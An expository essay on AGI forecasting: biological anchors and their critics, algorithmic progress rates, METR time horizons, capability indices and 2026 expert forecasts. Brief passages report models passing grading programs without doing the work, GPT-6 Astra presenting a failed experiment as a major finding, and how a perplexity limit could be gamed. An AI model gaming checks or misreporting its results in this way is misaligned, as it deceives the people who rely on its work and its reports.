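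Cotra had accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would steadily halve the computing power needed, but Yudkowsky didn't believe that a steady halving could represent it. Her rate implied that algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, so a programmer with fifty times the computing power should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 using methods from before deep learning. He thought this was plainly wrong, because the neural networks of 2006 barely improved when people made them larger. New methods had made it possible to use more computing power, and he expected people to reach AGI by some less compute-intensive method that nobody could yet specify.

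Christiano described a chess experiment in which the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the level of play chosen as the goal. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks more important for that goal. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs can't play that well with any practical amount of computing.

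Finally, Yudkowsky pointed to "Platt's law", Charles Platt's half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fit the rule, with a median forecast of 2050.

### Upper bounds and kidneys

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed AGI would come from the methods of 2020. Her calculation gives a date by which one expensive route becomes affordable. By then somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper limit. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes the case at more length. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability in the near term, when data or regulation might cause delays, and to underestimate it in the long term, when people would have had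 time to find other routes. She treated the result as a rough central estimate.

An upper limit holds only if the expensive route leads to AGI. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and thought the route probably didn't lead there. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky disagreed, at least for something close to the GPT design with decades of further innovation, and this is their central disagreement. He was also unimpressed by Platt's law, because past forecasts fit it only loosely and because, if AGI arrives in the middle of this century, "a few decades" will have been a reasonable answer for several decades.

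The analogy with 20 watts needs a different reply. Cotra had compared natural and artificial devices that do the same job, such as kidneys and dialysis machines, or leaves and solar panels, and estimated from these comparisons that AI systems were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, one defender of the method said that this reasoning "kinda sorta works" in a few cases where people know the answer, but called the evidence small and fragile. The defender suggested checking more devices and repeating the comparison for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap stays the same.

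In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons, such as the one with kidneys, have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020. They would have given nearly the same gap twenty years earlier or later. Cotra's calculation nevertheless treats the result as the requirement for 2020 algorithms and applies later progress to it. If the estimate describes the algorithms of some other year, the requirement is off by all the algorithmic progress between that year and 2020. Over twenty years, that is a factor of about 250 at Cotra's rate of progress, or more than three billion at threefold a year.

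### What happened by 2026

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander checked several of Cotra's assumptions against later evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used John Crox's 2025 evaluation of a related model, which Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Davidson's model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year, and that physical computation alone had grown 3.6-fold. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but ignored that developers were running each training job for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which became 3 times as efficient each year rather than the 1.3 times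 they expected. Their yearly multiple was therefore too low by a factor of 2.3 for algorithms and about 1.3 for computation. Over six years, the combined shortfall compounds to nearly 700-fold.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 study of image-recognition programs. Matching AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error, since a halving every 16 months is still only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet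 had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one.

By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 would produce twelve tenfold increases by about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would produce them by about 2032. Cotra's median was later than both dates because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Crox's corrected numbers. The new growth rates alone moved the model's central date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement for automating everything, from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, after estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. So part of the correction relied on evidence about what AI could do.

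It is also too early to say whether the corrected forecast was right. Alexander judged it by how well it agreed with other people's current expectations, which put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Crox tested the growth rates against data, but nobody can test the requirement of about 10^35 until someone builds an AGI.

Alexander thought Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050 but wrong, so far, about the reason. No new approach had replaced deep learning, and larger models had kept improving in a mostly predictable way. He gave more credit to the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had complained that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, citing algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for rates such as that of algorithmic progress.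 Ranges would have widened the forecast, which gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many people now expect.

### How fast algorithms improve

The corrected figure of threefold a year is only one estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (second version, February 2026) cites two groups of researchers who found gains of about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold.

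Anson Ho, that paper's first author, has since written in an essay for Epoch AI that the evidence is weak. Researchers need to know each model's training computation, ability and release date, but companies often keep the training computation secret, and the tests of ability soon become too easy. Published estimates, with their error ranges, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One of Ho's own papers assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make the true rate nine times slower. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Including post-training, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

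Ho finds his own guess of tenfold a year hard to reconcile with how AI systems have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data may explain much of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with every combination of design and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

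The other explanation is that some improvements help larger models more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Ho discusses, compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, although the largest experiments used only 10^18. If this is right, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas is the growing benefit of a few old ones as developers use more computation. This explanation also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that no fixed ratio relates the computation old methods need to the computation new ones need.

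| Estimate | Gain per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Crox's corrected input | 3 | 2.1 |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1.3 |
| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10 | 1.0 |

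All the later estimates are faster than Cotra's, but they still differ enough to move a forecast by years.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed a little about how much computation it uses to train its models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Outsiders had usually guessed that training took more computation than this.

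If outsiders overestimate how much computation the models used, they underestimate algorithms, because the models reached the same ability with less computation. Growth from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^26 six years later is at most 3.2-fold a year, slower than the 3.6-fold in Crox's evaluation. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. On a logarithmic scale, their share is a little under half in Crox's numbers. It rises to 64% if Ho's tenfold guess for algorithms is used instead.

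The pace may also have changed recently. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text before any post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More computation could explain some of this acceleration, so it isn't a direct measure of progress in algorithms. But a forecaster who extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would have missed the acceleration, much as forecasters missed the fall in the cost of genome sequencing.

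### A bad measurement or a missing precedent

Cotra's largest known error was in the growth rate she assumed for a trend, and it had little to do with how much the brain resembles an AI. With the same anchors and a better growth rate, her forecast date would have been a decade or two earlier.

That trend matters so much because AGI has no fixed design. Once neuroscientists know what level of detail an emulation needs, the brain limits how far programmers can reduce the computation. There is no known lower limit of this kind for AGI, and the computation it requires falls whenever someone finds a better way to train a model. An AGI forecaster therefore has to predict the effect of new ideas as well as the price of computers. Yudkowsky was right that this was the weak point, but too pessimistic in thinking that nobody could graph it. The estimates are still very imprecise, ranging from twofold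 to fiftyfold a year.

If AGI requires 10^35 FLOP and computation grows 3.6-fold a year, that range gives dates from 2034, at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, to 2025, at the fastest. Few people think AGI arrived in 2025, so either algorithms have improved more slowly than fiftyfold a year or the requirement is higher than 10^35 FLOP.

Fast progress also means that uncertainty about the compute required adds fewer years to the range of forecast dates. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute crosses the thirteen powers of ten between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor in less than 13 years. On the trend for ordinary computers, crossing the seven powers of ten between an emulation based on spiking neurons and one that tracks the metabolome takes 45 years. While effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, a forecaster can know far less about what AGI requires than about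 what emulation requires and still give a narrower range of dates for the hardware.

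## Forecasting AGI from tests of what AI can do

Forecasters can give AI systems tasks, record how well they do, and extend the trend, instead of starting from the brain's computing power. This takes no theory of how much computation intelligence needs, and by 2026 several organisations were publishing such measurements. Premise 5, that there is no measure of how far away AGI is, is therefore partly out of date. But to predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster also has to decide what result would count as AGI.

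### The length of task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR collected tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed people with relevant expertise as they did them. It then gave the same tasks to each model and fitted a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is

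P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Finally, METR plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculated how long the horizon took to double.

In the first version, which used 170 tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

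| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work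 week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The ranges are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models, and timing people on them is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a great deal. Many of these tasks were also the kinds that AI companies train their models to do.

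Models sometimes satisfy the grading program without doing the work. Reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

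The trend has held up better than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. If METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis did not test, the doubling time could be wrong too.

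A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond it, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may be an artifact of the scale. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in task length adds nearly the same difficulty, which makes the recent trend safer to extend.

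### One trend and several finishing lines

The date formula for computing power works for time horizons too, with doublings in place of tenfold increases:

months to wait = D × log2(threshold ÷ h)

D is the doubling time in months. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, a month of work (about 167 hours) was 2.1 doublings away and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) was 5.6. The table also shows results for a doubling time that returns to 196 days, or 6.4 months, and for a forecaster who requires 80% success. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which lowers the starting point to 8 hours.

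| Success rate | Doubling time | One week of work | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 months | November 2026 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 50% | 6.4 months | November 2026 | December 2027 | November 2029 |
| 80% | 3.6 months | July 2027 | March 2028 | April 2029 |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast more than error in measuring the starting horizon does. Moving the threshold from a week to a year delays the forecast date by 20 months on the fast trend and three years on the slow one. An error of 2.3 times in the starting horizon would move every date by only about four months on the fast trend.

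Reliability could matter more than either. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, b in the fitted curve is about 0.86, and the 99% horizon on the same curve is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. A model that finishes a week's work half the time would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. METR has little data at that end of the curve, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons. But someone who needs an AI to work unsupervised may care most about reliability that high.

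It is hard to say what time horizon would count as AGI. In an online discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of the paper's authors said that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could do any task a person could, however long. An exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon, but infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite period if each takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, in November 2029. If each takes 20% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 18 months, in May 2028. The author said that any choice between such figures would rely heavily on prior beliefs, and the paper left the calculation out. The paper extrapolated only to one-month tasks, and got dates of 2027 and 2029–2030.

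All these dates also apply mainly to software. A model with a year-long horizon on programming tasks might still be unable to teach a class or run a negotiation, and most definitions of AGI cover much more than programming.

### Scores on many tests

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which is similar to the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

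score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one that never took the same tests, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of tests. When models reach full marks on a test, researchers can add a harder one without starting a new scale.

Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The overall scores are uncertain by a couple of points, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

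The index is a good record of which models are ahead and how quickly the best are improving, but no score on it corresponds to AGI. A forecaster could extend the curve to estimate when a model will reach 200 points, but nobody knows what such a model could do.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI on a scale that ends at 100%, which means matching a well-educated adult. It gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The two models came out 29 months apart, so progress averaged about one point a month. At that rate, an AI would score 100% in early 2029.

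Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and the details of these scores make it weaker. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Unless someone solves that problem, the total can't pass 90%, however quickly the other abilities improve. Adding the ten scores together also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A commenter on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) cited a different scoring rule, which penalises uneven abilities and lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. Even with AGI defined, a model's measured distance from it depends on how the scores are combined.

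AI can also reach the target score on a test without having the effects forecasters expected. For OpenAI's GDPval test, hundreds of experts prepared realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on the test, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. A forecaster who equated parity on GDPval with the automation of office work would have been wrong about the consequences, even after predicting the test result correctly.

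### Test scores and useful work

To investigate this gap, Epoch AI's staff gave six models realistic tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong and colleagues report that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

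That was not enough to make the work usable. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their text too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Someone had to understand the experiment well enough to spot the mistake, and gaining that understanding is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

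*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the study in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's own index. Models with nearly the same index score can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an employer.

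This study is biased towards making AI look unready because it excludes work that AI can already do. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The study also covers only one small research organisation, whose staff both wrote the requirements and did the grading.

Paid freelance work gives a different picture of the speed of progress. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare AI's work with a professional's on 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the share of projects that the best system did at least as well as the professional rose more than sixfold in eight months, from 2.5% to 16.1%.

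AI models do poorly on the same kinds of task in study after study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming and mathematics. Most of the tests that are easiest to plot also have answers that a computer can check, so a trend in test scores probably overstates progress on other tasks.

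*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's success on their own internal work. For the leading models of September 2026, the tests implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If we start from 12 minutes and keep the 3.6-month doubling time, AI reaches an 80% horizon of one year of work in September 2030 instead of April 2029. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than test scores suggested, which would make the date later still.

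The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Naam converted index scores into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured. His critics also noted that some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible. Such tasks would lower AI's success rate at work, but not on METR's tests if METR has removed them. Even a much smaller gap would be important, because a forecast of when AI will do people's jobs should start from how well it does them now.

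### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure that needs no tasks, for use in a proposed agreement between AI companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when they can show adequate safeguards. Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can apply.

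Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability p to the piece that actually comes next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to measure, it falls smoothly as models improve, and nobody has to write new tasks when the old ones become too easy.

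Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, the result depends on which text a company chooses, and a company could avoid a limit by making its model slightly worse at prediction without making it less useful. He also objected that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason and use tools. That training can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

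Another problem with using perplexity to measure distance to AGI is that human performance doesn't show what perplexity AGI would need. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had people play the prediction game and found them worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. AI passed the human level on this measure years ago without becoming AGI. A forecaster would have to use other tests to find out what a model with a given perplexity can do, and the forecast would then depend on those tests.

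### Forecasting without a record of success

Forecasters who don't trust any of these measures can use the method in Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which estimates the chance of AGI from little more than how long people have been trying to build it. The method treats each past year as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't.

The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The rule has an absurd consequence for AGI. It would have told the researchers at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 that they had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number that reflects some general knowledge about technology. If f is the chance of success in the first year, then after n failed years

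chance next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

chance within k years = k ÷ (1/f + n + k − 1)

Counting from 1956, 70 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2026. The table shows the chance of AGI in the following year and in the following ten years for several values of f.

| First-year chance, f | AGI in 2027 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
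| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Davidson's central value was about 1 in 300. The starting year makes little difference at that value. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 2.6% to 3.1%. Under Laplace's rule, the same change would raise it from 12% to 40%.

The result depends mostly on f, and choosing f means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that AGI supposedly resembles. If AGI is like a famous mathematical conjecture, Bergal's rate of 0.6% a year suggests an f of about 1 in 170 and a 4% chance by 2036. If it is like other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and we guess that half of these succeed within fifty years, f is about 1 in 51 and the chance is 7.7%. But people remember successful technologies better than abandoned ones, so this second estimate may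 be too high. No reference class is obviously right, and history can't settle the choice because AGI has never been built.

Davidson also let each 1% increase in the number of researchers, or in the computation they use, count as a trial, because twenty years of intense research should count for more than twenty years of neglect. A year in which computation grows 3.6-fold contains about 129 such trials. Combining the variations, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

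The method deliberately leaves out what current AI can do. In 2021 that made it useful as a check on more elaborate models and as a starting point that forecasters could adjust for other evidence. By late 2026 there was so much other evidence that the starting point mattered far less. Even the count of failures had become disputable. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and concluded that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. Under a slightly looser definition, AGI would already have been achieved and the run of failures would have ended.

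### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters who looked at the same evidence in 2026 gave very different dates for AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has used "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its forecast the same month in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The table compares these with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

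| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What the AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | What people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if it happens this century |
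| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, if it happens this century |

Definitions can move forecast dates by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. The second date is 69 years later, although the two should be close because an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

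So definitions may explain much of the difference between Legg's forecast and that of the institute's panel. An AI could match a typical person long before it beat a strong professional in every office job, from tax law to air traffic control, and a single job in which it still fell short would delay the panel's date. The institute also asked about occupations, and that wording produced the later answer in the researchers' survey.

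Different definitions can't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat strong professionals in nearly every occupation, so the project's target is at least about as hard as the panel's. If only the definitions differed, the project's dates should be later. Instead, the project thinks there may be an even chance before 2028, while the panel's experts gave an easier target only a 25% chance by 2039. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the institute polled its panel about six months earlier, before GPT-6 and the autumn's mathematical results, but only extraordinary news could shorten a forecast by more than twenty years in six months.

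The main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. The AI Futures update is unanimous that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the update, looked for such an effect. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

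Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measurement also uses points on Epoch's index, and gaining twice as many points a year may not mean twice as much progress in any other sense.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't reconcile the two forecasts. Suppose the panel's experts assumed that research would continue at its old pace. Their median date was 24 years away, and a permanent doubling of speed would bring it forward to 2038. Reaching the same target by the end of 2027 would take 24 years of progress in a little over one year, so research would have to go about twenty times faster. The AI Futures forecast therefore depends on the acceleration continuing to grow as better AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this,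 but experience of a twofold speed-up is very little evidence for predicting a twentyfold one.
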